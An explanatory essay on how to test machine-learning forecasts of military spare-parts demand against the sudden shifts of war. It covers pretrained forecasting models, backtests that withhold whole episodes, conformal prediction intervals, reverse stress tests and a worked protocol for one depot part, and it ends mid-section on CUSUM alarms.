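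The Air Force could retrain an AI model regularly during a war. This would help with later shipments, but a unit will have packed its first kit before the first combat data arrive. Retraining also requires quick access to data, and the Air Force designed its databases for running maintenance day to day. Zhang and colleagues found that extracting even ordinary maintenance records meant working through scripts, drop-down lists and nested menus, then cleaning the data extensively. Armed forces have also caused some of the scarcity themselves by losing wartime records or removing them as anomalies, as the Air Force did with data from 1991.

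### Borrowing data from elsewhere

An armed force with no wartime records of its own might draw on data about sudden changes in other fields by using a pretrained forecasting model. Developers train these models on large collections of time series such as sales, traffic and weather. A forecaster gives the model a window of recent values, perhaps the last 120 months of orders for a part. The model typically rescales the numbers, splits them into short segments and passes them through a neural network whose settings stay fixed. The network outputs the values that usually followed similar windows in its training data.

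Suppose a model's input window shows monthly demand of about 100 for 21 months, then about 500 for three. In some training series a jump like this lasted, and in others it reversed, as after a sales promotion. If 60% of similar jumps reversed, a model trained to minimize squared error would forecast about 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 500 = 260. The forecast depends on how often jumps reversed in training data such as shop sales and road traffic, and jumps in wartime demand may reverse more or less often.

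Pretrained models suit short records. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) compared them with classical methods and XGBoost on 30 datasets, giving the conventional methods between 2% and 100% of the available training data. The pretrained models won at every size on 16 datasets, and a conventional method caught up at some size on the other 14. For seasonal series with fewer than 700 observations, the pretrained models were the safest choice when only part of the history was available. Five to fifteen years of monthly orders give 60 to 180 observations, so spare parts seem to fall in this group.

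The datasets Jerome and Simon used did not look much like demand for spare parts. Where a collection held many series, they averaged a sample of them, usually no more than 50, into one, which smooths away months without orders. They also removed a long run of constant values from one dataset because it would have broken the error measure, but a part that nobody orders for a year produces such a run. Further training on a dataset's own history rarely helped, and it raised errors by as much as 52% on short series.

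Model size alone does not determine accuracy. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) forecast two years of daily electricity use in a single home. A model with 49,500 parameters, trained from scratch, had an average error of 4.28. TimesFM, a pretrained model with over 500 million parameters, had an error of 4.49 after further training on the same data. Karaouli and colleagues take this as evidence for small, specialized models. But TiReX, another pretrained model in their results, had an error of 3.78 with the same window and forecast length and no further training. If the test days were the same, the most accurate model for that home was a pretrained one. One household is too little evidence to generalize from, and its data included no disruption like a war.

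### False changes and lasting ones

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, gave 21 models 336 past readings of quantities such as electricity use and weather, and had them forecast the next 96. They then corrupted the past readings in four ways and repeated the test. Two of the faults were mild, a brief spike with distorted timing and a break in the usual relation between several series. No model's median rise in error exceeded 18% under either. The other two imitated a change in the underlying process. In one, the trend, level and seasonal pattern shifted near the end of the past readings while blocks of readings went missing. In the other, a faulty sensor's error spread to related series. These two faults often multiplied errors more than a hundredfold.

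| Model | Rank on undamaged data (of 21) | Rank by median rise in error | Error on damaged data ÷ error on undamaged data |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS, a neural network | 1 | 7 | 55 |
| TimesFM, pretrained | 2 | 18 | 555 |
| iTransformer, a neural network | 3 | 21 | 272 |
| Chronos, pretrained | 11 | 17 | 513 |
| Moirai, pretrained | 13 | 10 | 366 |
| LSTM, an older neural network | 14 | 2 | 1.1 |
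| Last observed value | 21 | 4 | 106 |

Zhao and colleagues call the three pretrained models the most accurate and the most fragile. This overstates their accuracy, because only TimesFM was near the top on undamaged data. Whether they were the most fragile depends on the measure. They had the three worst error ratios, but iTransformer had a larger median rise in error than any of them. Half the test cases used the mild kinds of damage, so the median falls near the border between mild and severe cases and is of little use to a planner concerned with severe ones. The ratio better reflects how bad the worst failures were.

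The most important finding for choosing a model is that accuracy on undamaged data did not predict which models would withstand the two severe types of damage. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03 for one type and 0.06 for the other.

Zhao and colleagues, however, damaged only the window and scored every model against the true, undamaged future, so the table does not forecast how these models would do in a war. The test rewarded models for ignoring the apparent change. In the parts example, the window would show orders jumping to 500, but the next month would bring 100. A forecast that repeated the last observed value would be wrong by 400, while a model that hardly reacted would score very well. If the jump lasted, as in a war, repeating the last value would work well and the model that hardly reacted would do badly. LSTM's near-perfect ratio may well mean that it would be slow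 to respond to a real break.

The test more closely resembles a different military problem, a false surge, in which inflated or duplicate orders make demand seem to have changed more than it has. On severely damaged data, the pretrained models had even larger errors than a forecast that repeated the last value, probably because they extended the false trend. A depot that used such a model could respond to a wave of duplicate orders with a far larger purchase.

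For a change that lasts, the better evidence is Dudley, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change*. They studied transformers, the type of neural network behind most pretrained forecasting models, on series in which the underlying relation switches once at an unknown time. The ideal forecaster in that setting considers every possible date for the switch:

forecast = sum over dates k of (probability that the switch came at k) × (forecast from the data since k)

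If orders run at 100 a month for 21 months and then 500 for three, with monthly noise of 20, an ideal forecaster assigns almost all the probability to a switch three months ago and forecasts close to 500. If orders rose only to 120, the probability would stay spread over many dates for months. Dudley and colleagues proved that a transformer can come as close as desired to this ideal for linear relations with a single switch. The proof shows that suitable settings exist but doesn't guarantee that training will find them, though the small transformers they trained did come close.

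Those transformers had been trained on thousands of artificial series that all contained a switch. Even so, the ones not given the date in advance made errors nearly ten times the usual level when the switch came. A model told of the switch one step later recovered at once, while those without that information needed several more observations. The model given the date beforehand avoided the large error because it stopped relying on the old relation in time, but it had no observations from the new regime and had to fall back on a general guess. A depot manager who knows only the date of an invasion is in much the same position.

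Before the switch, the uninformed models were less accurate than the informed one because they hedged against a change that might come at any moment. A peacetime backtest would penalize that hedging.

Dudley and colleagues then tested the idea on real episodes from Thailand between 1980 and 2021 in which government policy changed the spread of a disease. They gave these episodes to a pretrained model without retraining it. When they also told the model how far each observation was from the policy change, its errors fell by about 25% for forecasts made shortly before the change. This improvement came from the timing alone, because every version of the model also received the direction of the change, up or down, and the other episodes as examples. The wartime equivalent would be records of demand before and after the start of earlier wars, which few armed forces have for any part.

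In one of the artificial tests, the new relation was almost the reverse of the old one, and the transformer learned to use the old data to predict the new. Peacetime records could be used the same way if planners knew how peacetime and wartime demand are related for each kind of part. However, the transformer learned the link in the test from many before-and-after pairs.

### An error floor for models that see only history

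The difficulty before a break has a mathematical form. Xu, Wang and Xu (2024), in *Intervention-Aware Forecasting*, treat a series as the output of a system that responds to its own past and to outside events, which they call interventions. In the simplest case,

future demand = a × past demand + b × U

where U is the intervention and b is how strongly demand responds to it. A model that sees only past demand cannot know U, so the best it can do is to average over the values U might take. Its error variance is then at least

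b² × variance of U

Suppose there is a 2% chance of war each month, and war raises demand from 100 to 500 parts. Then U is 1 in war and 0 in peace, and b is 400. The best forecast from history is 100 + 0.02 × 400 = 108 parts. The variance of U is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, so the lowest possible mean squared error is 400² × 0.0196, or about 3,100. That is a typical error of 56 parts before any ordinary noise.

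That typical error combines two very different errors, since the forecast of 108 is wrong by 8 in peace and by 392 in war. A model trained only on peacetime records would forecast 100 and, in a backtest on those records, have an error below the supposed floor, because the floor applies to a record that contains wars as often as they really happen.

The formula does not depend on the model, so a larger network or a longer history cannot lower the floor. A longer history does reduce the error in estimating the peacetime average. With monthly noise of 20, extending the record from 24 months to a century would cut the typical peacetime error from 20.4 parts to 20.0.

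The result depends on assumptions that may not hold in a real war. Xu and colleagues assume that interventions are independent of the past, but an army that is about to invade stocks up first. American demand for body armour plates rose elevenfold in the quarter in which the invasion of Iraq began, and the early orders would have given a model some indication of the rise. Their general formula, for nonlinear systems, replaces b with the slope of demand at a given point. This is best read as an approximation, because demand that levels off, for example once every soldier has armour, can vary much less than the slope suggests.

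Dai, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this floor the "Autoregressive Blindness Bound" and use it to argue against a single pretrained model for every field. They point out that spikes in share prices and heart traces have unrelated causes, so a model trained on both learns little more than smoothing. They also cite research in which larger models did better on data like their training data and worse on other data. Two of the four authors also wrote the paper that derived the floor, so *Position* is not independent support for it. Dai and colleagues accept that pretrained models are useful when a forecaster has almost no historical data. Their case against universal models is plausible but stronger than the evidence, since Jerome and Simon found that such models beat the alternatives on half of their datasets.

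Xu and colleagues also show that when several independent interventions affect demand, learning one of them in advance lowers the error variance by the amount that intervention contributes. Suppose wartime demand for a part depends on how far units drive, which adds a typical error of 150 parts, and on whether commanders issue it more widely, which adds 200. Together they give an error of √(150² + 200²) = 250 parts. Learning the distance in advance reduces the error to 200, while learning the commanders' decision reduces it to 150, so a planner with time to ask only one question should ask about the decision.

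This assumes that the model has already learned how demand responds to each intervention, which requires records in which the intervention varied.

### What plans and activity data would have to supply

*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well forecasters learn a series' response to the factors that drive it. It took 100 series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, and imposed exact rules for how each series responds to between one and five drivers. Each model received a history in which the drivers had changed several times, along with the drivers' future values, and had to forecast the series. In half of the tasks the future drivers took values that had occurred in the history, and in the other half they moved beyond anything in it.

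Ashok and colleagues measured skill as the percentage improvement over repeating the last value. Every model's skill was between 48% and 85% on familiar driver values and between −7% and 50% on new ones. Linear regression fell from 49% to −7%, which is worse than repeating the last value. Large language models, which process the numbers as text, did best overall. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 72.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, compared with 61% to 65% for the best pretrained forecasting models and 43% for XGBoost. Stronger language models have come out since, and they may narrow the gap between familiar and new values.

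War mostly brings new values of the drivers, and forecasting in war would be harder than this test in several ways. The models were given the exact future values of the drivers, whereas the American ration forecast of 2003 assumed half as many troops as were deployed. Skill on new values also fell as more drivers changed together, which should not happen to a model that has learned the rules. A move from training grounds to a desert war changes distance, load, heat and road surface at once. The test histories also held at least 1,000 readings, many times more than a monthly record of orders.

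Encouragingly for planners, models trained on data with more changes in the drivers of demand did better when those drivers took new values. An armed force can create such changes in peacetime by running some exercises at close to wartime intensity and recording consumption.

A model cannot learn the effect of an input that never varies in its training data. If every truck in the records drove on paved roads, the terrain column contains only "paved", and the model has no basis for changing its forecast when "desert" is entered for next month. Each extra input therefore needs past cases in which it varied, as well as a value for the coming war.

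| Input | Who could know its value before a war | Where past variation could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven, sorties, landings | Planners at headquarters | High-intensity exercises |
| Terrain, heat and load | Planners, once they know where the force will fight | Equipment trials and exercises in similar places |
| Stock targets and who is entitled to an item | Commanders, if they decide in advance | Earlier changes of rule, such as the wider issue of body armour |
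| What the enemy does | Nobody with certainty | Other countries' wars |

Xu and colleagues built a model that reads short texts, such as weather reports, alongside a time series, and it beat leading models that used history alone. A similar model could use military plans written as text, such as operation orders. But an army can pair only a few operation orders with records of what the operations consumed, while researchers can pair weather reports with daily measurements over many years.

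Simulation could supply some of the missing variation. Posadas and colleagues recommended it as an alternative to machine learning, though they proposed their own institute's product. A simulator can generate hundreds of wars of different lengths, in different places and with different forces, and a model could train on all of them. But the model would learn whatever consumption factors the simulator's designers put in. If they assumed that a tank's track shoes last as long in the desert as on a training ground, the model would forecast too few shoes for a desert war, however many simulated wars it had trained on.

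## Tests that could reveal the failure before a war

A model trained on peacetime orders will usually do well in a backtest on other months of peace, but that is not evidence of how it will do in a war. If an analyst trains a model on four peaceful years of orders and tests it on a fifth, the score estimates the model's error in another peaceful year. More peacetime test data would make that estimate more precise but no more relevant to war. Simulated wars have a similar limitation, since a model trained on them will usually do well on more wars from the same simulator, which is not evidence about a real war.

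The US Army's Joint Munitions Command, which supplies ammunition, has tested a machine-learning forecasting model. *Joint Munitions Command's resupply model aims to revolutionize ammo logistics* (Feldman, 2025) reports that the model made nearly 27,300 forecasts for 79 supply sites in the continental United States between January and August 2024, with 74% accuracy, compared with 25% for the existing ammunition system. Feldman does not define accuracy, but a gap that wide is probably real. The sites supply troops in training, however, so the test did not include forecasts of demand in battle.

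The model that scores best in peacetime can also be the wrong one for war. The machine-learning project that the Defense Logistics Agency revived in 2025 cut over-forecasts by a simulated $102 million on a sample of 50,000 items and raised average accuracy by 3.5%, according to Bella. A model can reduce over-forecasts simply by forecasting less, but forecasts that are too low do more harm in a war. Bella also reports that the forecasts the armed services send to the agency improve on its own statistical ones only 25% of the time. Even a sensible request for extra parts before a deployment lowers that percentage if the deployment is cancelled.

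Even a test period that contains a break may not identify the best model. *4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper about forecasting software, gives US unemployment as an example. Cross-validation, which scores models on parts of the training data, chose linear models for all four forecast lengths. Between April 2010 and August 2025, those models did 9 to 35% worse than a forecast that repeated the last value. Most of the error came from the only large break in the 185-month test period, probably the jump in unemployment in spring 2020. Models built from decision trees looked better at long range, but the difference could have been due to chance, and statistical tests could not rule out any of the ten models as the best.

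### Withholding a whole war

In a regime-held-out test, the analyst removes an entire episode, such as a deployment, a large exercise or a disaster, from the training data. The model then forecasts that episode from the information available the day before it began. The analyst repeats this for every episode on record.

Whether a backtest reveals a failure depends on which data the analyst withholds. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) trained a neural network, Graph WaveNet, on counts from 716 road sensors and tested it on weekends. The average error was 15.4 vehicles per 15 minutes when the training sample included weekends and 29.3 when an equally large sample contained only weekdays. Training on all the weekdays reduced the error only to 24.7, while a sample of only weekends gave 15.6. The weekday-only models failed because their training data contained no weekends,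 and a backtest on withheld weekdays could not have revealed that failure.

Several mistakes can make a military version of this test look better than it should:

- The analyst gives the model the mileage that units actually drove instead of the mileage that planners expected. It is worth running the test both ways, because the difference between the two errors is the part that came from the plan.
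- Someone chooses the model's settings or inputs after seeing the withheld war, as Wallace did in picking landings to explain the C-5's demand for parts in 1990.
- The training data include the months just before and after the episode, when units were stocking up or returning parts.
- A cleaning rule has already removed the episode's largest orders as atypical.

A test on records from the 1991 Gulf War would have flagged the 24-month average that the US Army still used for vehicle parts in 2003. But such a test can only show how a model would have done in past episodes. Exercises have no enemy, and units fire only the ammunition that organizers issue. Disasters show how fast a forecast reacts to a surge in demand for rations, fuel or generators, but not for tank tracks. Where supply ran out, the records withheld for testing understate demand, so a forecast that was too low can appear correct.

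### What five wars can prove

Suppose a model passes this test on five past wars. If its true chance of failing in any one war is p, the chance of five passes in a row is (1 − p)⁵. With p at 45%, that chance is still about one in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level,

highest failure rate compatible with five passes = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%

An analyst would need 29 wars without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 10%. One failure in five wars would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 66%. Testing a model on thousands of parts does not narrow this range much, because a war affects demand for most of them at once.

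The calculation also assumes that wars are comparable draws from one population. Britain based its shell stocks on the South African war, which was not comparable to the war in France that followed, so 45% understates the real uncertainty. No armed force is likely to have enough wars on record to certify a model by this method.

When a test shows that a forecast was only half of actual demand, an analyst can look for the reason, such as a wrong mileage plan, faster wear or a data-cleaning rule that deleted the surge, and can often fix the problem before the next war.

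### Scoring each regime separately

If a record contains more than one regime, a single average error can hide how badly a model performs in the worst one. For example, a model that misses by 10 parts a month in 57 months of peace and by 400 parts a month in three months of crisis has an average error of 29.5 parts a month, which is close to neither figure. Calculating accuracy and coverage separately for each regime avoids this problem.

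Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three pretrained forecasting models on traffic speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. They chose sensors on roads prone to congestion and sorted the forecast periods into three groups: free-flowing if traffic stayed above 55 mph, congested if it stayed below 25 mph, and otherwise in transition. They also included a simple lookup, which makes a forecast from what happened in the training data after speeds similar to the sensor's current speed.

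| Bay Area, one hour ahead | Average error overall (mph) | Average error in transitions (mph) | Coverage of 90% intervals in transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-T5 | 3.07 | 11.04 | 65.0% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 3.04 | 11.11 | 54.9% |
| Moirai | 3.09 | 11.33 | 71.6% |
| Historical lookup | 3.11 | 11.05 | 81.7% |

All three models looked accurate overall because traffic flowed freely most of the time. In Los Angeles, the lookup's overall error was 12.9 mph, compared with about 6 mph for the models. In the Bay Area, the lookup was nearly as accurate as the models and its intervals were better, although Wang and colleagues describe it as far less accurate overall.

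The intervals failed because they had the wrong shape. When a road is close to breaking down, traffic either keeps moving at about 65 mph or drops to about 15, and the models forecast something in between. Widening the intervals after each miss raised coverage by at most about three percentage points. Mixing in draws from the historical lookup raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage from 54.9% to 71.2%, but made the intervals 50 to 80% wider. Demand just before a possible war has a similar shape. If next month will bring orders of either 100 or 500, a forecast of 300 plus or minus 50 will be wrong either way, and a planner is better off with separate forecasts for peace and war.

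The 55% figure probably exaggerates the fault, because Wang and colleagues sorted the periods by how the traffic turned out. Even an ideal 90% interval misses more than one time in ten among cases selected for their unusual outcomes. A military analyst who defined war months as months of high demand would make the same mistake. A label that does not depend on demand, such as the date of a deployment order, is better.

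Scoring by regime can also change which model an analyst prefers. In the study by Bishi and colleagues, the pretrained model Chronos-2 ranked second of six on weekdays but fifth on weekends, when a simple historical average beat it. This kind of scoring needs data from each regime, so an armed force with only peacetime records can at most score exercises, small deployments and routine months separately.

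### Injecting a jump of known size

When the records contain no war, an analyst can simulate a wartime jump in demand by copying a real peacetime record, multiplying demand from some month onwards by 2, 3, 5 or 12, and running the copy through the whole process, including data cleaning and the calculation of purchases. Since the original and the copy are otherwise identical, any difference between the results comes from the jump. Multiplying is better than adding a fixed number of parts, because 50 extra orders would be a huge increase for one item and hardly noticeable for another. Sprangers and colleagues warn of the same problem with the fixed-size disturbances in their software.

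The analyst should run the test twice, once with a jump in demand that lasts and once with one that reverses after a month or two. A model that responds to neither jump will cause shortages in a war, while one that follows both will lead to overbuying after a wave of duplicate orders.

Dai and colleagues propose scoring such tests by *time to recovery*, the number of periods after a break until the model's error returns to its earlier average. If demand jumps from 100 to 500 parts a month and forecasts are made one month ahead, repeating the last value scores one month and a 24-month average scores 24. Exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.2 scores 17 if recovery means coming within ten parts of the right level. For a part with an eight-month lead time, no method can recover before the ninth month of war, because every forecast for the first eight months was made in peacetime. The score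 leaves out the size of the early errors, so the analyst should also add up the missing parts.

Bishi and colleagues found no sign that larger changes in the data are harder tests for pretrained models. They compared nine naturally occurring changes in traffic data, such as the change from weekdays to weekends or from rush hours to quiet ones. They measured each change's severity mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is how far the readings would have to move, on average, to turn one set of values into the other.

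In the data from the 716 sensors, weekends were the mildest change, with a distance of 55, compared with 142 for quiet hours. Yet on weekends Chronos-2's error rose by 29% and TimesFM's by 8%, while in quiet hours both models' errors fell by about a third. Across all nine changes, the correlation between severity and harm was −0.47, which could easily be chance with so few cases. It arose partly because quiet hours were easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured harm against a historical average, the correlation disappeared, but weekends were still the worst case.

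Their explanation is that these models rescale each input window by its own average and spread before forecasting, and then reverse the rescaling. As a result,

forecast from (a × data + b) = a × (forecast from data) + b

A model that forecasts 104 parts from a record averaging 100 will forecast 520 if the analyst multiplies every month by five. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this on the released models, and doubling a real window exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecast. Scaling the whole record therefore doesn't show how such a model would handle a wartime jump in demand. The jump has to fall inside the input window, so that the input includes both peacetime and wartime demand.

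"Harmless" in the paper's title refers to the model, not to a depot. If all quantities grow fivefold, an error of 10 parts becomes an error of 50, and a depot that sized its safety stock for errors of 10 would run out. The study covers only traffic and two pretrained models, and scaling was the only injected change it tested.

The shape and length of a change can also affect forecasts. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) generated series that repeatedly rise steadily for a fixed number of steps, then fall for the same number. They gave Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 200 steps and asked for the next 200. TimesFM-2.5 failed to continue the pattern when each phase lasted 25 steps or more, and Chronos-2 failed when it lasted 50 or more. A 200-step record with 50-step phases contains only three reversals, and Jander and colleagues could not tell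 whether the models failed because the phases were long or because they saw so few reversals. A military record that includes one war has at most two reversals, at the war's beginning and end.

Adding artificial jumps to past demand data is a good way to find a model that reacts slowly, a cleaning rule that deletes the first month of a surge, or a purchasing rule that blocks larger orders. The test doesn't establish whether a war would cause a jump of that size. It also leaves out hoarding, shortages and links between parts unless the analyst simulates them, for example by limiting the quantity issued to the stock available and duplicating some orders.

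### Prediction intervals and the assumption behind them

A prediction interval that accurately reflected the uncertainty would alert a planner to the risk even if the forecast was wrong. *Conformal prediction* is a popular way to build intervals because it works with any model and does not assume that errors follow a bell curve. The analyst sets aside a calibration set of months that the model did not train on and records how far the forecast missed in each.

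With 19 such months and a target of 90%, the analyst sorts the errors from smallest to largest and picks the one in position 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If that error is 35 parts, the interval for next month is the forecast plus or minus 35. If next month resembles the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them, or 90%, it is no larger than 35.

Here, "resembles" means that the months must be *exchangeable*, so that every ordering of them is equally likely. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website whose traffic triples permanently after it appears in a viral video. Errors from before the video can't be used to predict errors afterwards. The first month of a war breaks exchangeability in the same way.

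Stocker and colleagues ran a simulation with 300 observations each for training, calibration and testing. At the start of the test, the average shifted by one standard deviation of the noise. Standard 90% intervals then covered about 84% of outcomes. Several adaptive methods kept coverage near 90%, but one that used only the 50 latest calibration errors fell to 81%, since all 50 came from before the shift. Relative to the noise, this shift was a twentieth the size of the jump from 100 to 500 parts when monthly noise is 20.

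One of the successful methods was adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). It adjusts the target miss rate α_t after every outcome:

next α_t = α_t + γ × (α − miss)

Here α is the miss rate that the planner wants (0.1 for a 90% interval), miss is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ sets the speed. A miss lowers α_t and so widens the next interval. Gibbs and Candès proved that, whatever the data do, the share of misses over T periods differs from α by at most

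(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ)

where α₁ is the starting value. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, two years of monthly data give a limit of 0.91/0.24, or about 3.8. A share of misses can never differ from its target by more than 1, so this guarantees nothing. Bringing the limit down to five percentage points takes 1,820 periods, which is about five years of daily data but 152 years of monthly data.

If the forecast stays at 100 in wartime while demand is 500, every month is a miss and lowers α_t by 0.009. After at most 12 misses, α_t falls below zero and the method returns an interval that contains every possible number. That interval is sure to include the true demand, but it doesn't help anyone decide how many parts to order.

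Other repairs need information that a planner lacks before a war. Some methods give more weight to the calibration months that most resemble the future, but *Predictive inference for time series* (2025) points out that they correct for a known shift, and the shift in a time series is rarely known. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) presents a method for series that switch between regimes, but it needs a model that predicts the regime and enough observations from each regime to calibrate well.

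A planner could instead treat each past war as one calibration case and record how far the forecast missed in it. With five wars, a 90% interval requires the error at rank 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, rounded up to 6, when the errors are ordered from smallest to largest, but there are only five errors. The method gives no finite 90% interval until there are nine wars. Using the largest of the five errors would give an interval with guaranteed coverage of five in six, or 83%, and only if the next war were exchangeable with the last five.

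Checking coverage, the share of actual demand that falls within a model's prediction intervals, reveals intervals that are too narrow even for ordinary months. Checking it on exercises and deployments also shows how quickly it drops when activity rises. Good coverage in peacetime gives reason to trust the model's safety stocks only for peacetime.

### Working backwards from an empty shelf

Unlike all the tests so far, which begin with a forecast, a reverse stress test begins with the failure and identifies the smallest change in demand that would cause it.

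At its reorder point, the fuel-pump depot from the first section has 122 pumps to cover expected demand of 80 over an eight-month lead time. The smallest lasting increase that empties the shelf before new pumps arrive is

breaking point = stock ÷ expected demand over the lead time = 122 ÷ 80 ≈ 1.5

Demand reaches the breaking point when it rises by a little over half. That point depends on timing, and just after a delivery of 240 pumps, with about 280 in stock, it would be 3.5 times peacetime demand. Since an enemy may attack at any time, the lower figure is safer for planning.

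To judge whether a war could raise demand by that much, the staff then split the increase into its causes. If units drive 16% farther, pumps wear out 16% faster per mile and the force has 16% more trucks, demand rises by 56% (1.16 × 1.16 × 1.16 = 1.56) and the depot runs out. None of those increases is large for a war. Some American equipment in Iraq in 2003 was used at up to 12 times its peacetime rate.

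Researchers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in 2022 used similar reasoning about Russia's supply lines in Ukraine. They simulated four possible campaigns and concluded that Russian units did not have enough trucks to sustain a major attack more than 160 kilometres beyond their railheads or seaports. Capturing Kyiv and occupying the eastern half of the country both required longer truck routes than that, while a campaign along the southern coast to Crimea could rely mostly on rail.

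This example is a weaker test than it looks. The 160-kilometre limit was both an assumption in all four simulations and a conclusion drawn from them. The researchers also made only rough estimates of demand from public sources, and they wrote after the attack on Kyiv had failed. But comparing a breaking point with a list of plans is a sound method, and it is much easier to tell whether a plan needs trucks beyond 160 kilometres than to predict how much fuel the army will use.

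A reverse stress test needs no wartime data and takes so little computing that it can be run on every item in a depot. Staff can then study the items with the lowest breaking points and longest lead times first. The result is not a probability, so staff must still judge what a war could do. The test also relies on accurate stock records. It would not have caught the 2003 shortage of generators for the Marines' assault vehicles, when depots shipped more than enough generators but most never reached the battalion.

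### Has the war in Ukraine validated the US Army's models?

Many of these difficulties would shrink if an armed force could test its models on another country's war. Charles Hamilton, the former head of Army Materiel Command, wrote in Defense One that data from supporting Ukraine "helped validate our predictive models while highlighting areas needing improvement". The models are part of the AMC Predictive Analytics Suite, a set of software tools.

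The Army article *Army predictive logistics underpins success in Europe* (Tyler, 2023) describes three tools. One lists broken equipment, the parts it needs, where those parts are and when they should arrive. Another matches donated equipment to units, and the third forecasts when ammunition will be available. A second Army article, *Army translates sustainment lessons learned into actionable innovation* (Tyler, 2024), adds forecasts of whether new Ukrainian units would be ready on time and warnings of late deliveries. These are mostly forecasts of supply. Software can accurately predict when a howitzer barrel will arrive without being able to predict how many barrels the guns will wear out. Hamilton does mention predicting component failures from usage and the environment, which would be a demand forecast, but does not say that anyone compared those predictions with failures in Ukraine.

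The equipment was largely American, but the people using and repairing it were Ukrainian. Defense News' *How the US Army is helping Ukraine with front line repairs* (2024) describes front-line units reporting faults through the messaging app Signal to translators, who passed them to American soldiers in Poland. An Army colonel said the Ukrainians were firing the M777 howitzer more than any American unit ever had. That makes the data valuable for measuring wear per round. It is less useful for predicting what American units would order, for several reasons:

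- Ukrainian crews also fire shells made to other NATO countries' designs, which shake the gun's chamber more than American ones.
- Ukraine needs far more barrels than the only American plant can make, so records of deliveries understate its demand.
- Nearly 60 countries have given Ukraine military aid, and the U.S. Army's *Three Years Later* notes that the equipment needs many different repair parts.
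- Ukrainian units have their own rules about when to replace a part and how many to keep.

Neither Hamilton nor the Army's articles report an error rate, a comparison with a simpler method or a list of the items tested. They also don't say whether the Army saved its forecasts before the events they predicted. Saved forecasts matter because the Army adjusted its tools during the war. Christopher Hill, who directs the command's analysis group, described the work as "almost like building an airplane while in flight". Those adjustments were right for Ukraine, but once developers have tuned a model on a war, that war can no longer serve as an independent test of it.

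The Army may have better evidence that it keeps secret. Judging by what it has published, the data plausibly improved the models, but we can't tell how well they would forecast American demand in a war. A fairly simple and convincing test would be for the Army to publish forecasts it saved in 2022 for a few dozen M777 parts, alongside actual use over the following year and the forecast from a 24-month average.

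### A protocol for one part

The tests work best together. Suppose the manager of the fuel pump has 15 years of monthly orders, including one year-long deployment and two large exercises, and wants to know whether a new machine-learning model is safe to use. The deployment and exercise numbers are invented.

Before running any tests, the manager writes down what counts as failure, which here means running out of pumps before an order placed on the first day of a war arrives. They therefore test forecasts of demand over eight months rather than next month's orders. The manager also checks how long a complete order takes to arrive, because the recorded lead time may cover only the first instalment.

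The manager then withholds the deployment and both exercises, plus three months on either side of each, and leaves their records uncleaned. The manager fits the models on the first seven years of the remaining data and uses the rest, about five years, to choose settings and run an ordinary backtest. The candidates include simple rules as well as the new model. Sprangers and colleagues found that simple statistical methods beat small machine-learning models in nine of ten comparisons on real series.

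In the backtest, eight-month demand should average 80 pumps, with a 90% interval of roughly 57 to 103. Those five years contain at most seven non-overlapping eight-month periods, and choosing the model's settings uses some of them, so even the peacetime result is approximate. Suppose the new model passes and is slightly more accurate than the 24-month average. The manager then opens the deployment records.

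| First eight months of the withheld deployment | Pumps |
|---|---|
| 24-month average | 80 |
| Machine-learning model trained on peacetime orders | 95 |
| Consumption factor × planned mileage | 128 |
| Consumption factor × actual mileage | 160 |
| Actual orders | 176 |

All the forecasts were too low. The forecast from planned mileage was 48 pumps too low, 32 because units drove farther than planned and 16 because they ordered more pumps per mile. Actual orders were 1.4 times that forecast, compared with 1.1 and 1.2 times in the two exercises.

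The manager then injects jumps of three and five times normal demand into the latest months of the peacetime record, mainly to see whether the cleaning step deletes them and how many months pass before the system recommends a larger purchase. Finally, the manager compares the breaking point of 1.5 times normal demand with the war plan, which calls for 1.5 million miles a month. That is three times the peacetime figure, so the depot would run out even if pumps wore out no faster per mile than usual.

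The manager fixed the decision rule at the start, so that nobody could adjust it to suit the results:

1. Use the new model for peacetime purchases if it beats the 24-month average on eight-month totals and its 90% intervals contain about nine outcomes in ten.
2. Use it to set the wartime requirement only if actual demand also fell inside its intervals in every withheld episode.
3. If it fails the second condition, take the forecast from the war plan and multiply it by the largest ratio seen in the withheld episodes.

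The model meets the first condition but not the second. The war plan implies 30 pumps a month, or 240 over eight months, and multiplying by 1.4 gives a requirement of 336. The depot can count on 122, so it is 214 pumps short.

Even if the next war were exchangeable with the three withheld episodes, its ratio would have a one in four chance of exceeding 1.4. A war against a large army would probably be harder on trucks than an exercise, so the true chance is likely to be higher, and the manager would have to set any margin for that by judgement.

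## Noticing the change in time, and planning for a wrong forecast

A depot that is 214 pumps short of its wartime requirement may still be short when a war starts, because the money did not come or nobody ran the tests. The manager then learns from incoming orders that the forecast is too low. The manager can tell sooner if orders rise sharply and normally vary little, but whether that is soon enough depends on the lead time.

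### An alarm for changed demand

The standard alarm is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for quality control. *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques*, an article from the 1960s, applied it to sales forecasts. The chart keeps a running total of how far orders exceed the forecast:

new total = old total + orders − expected orders − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

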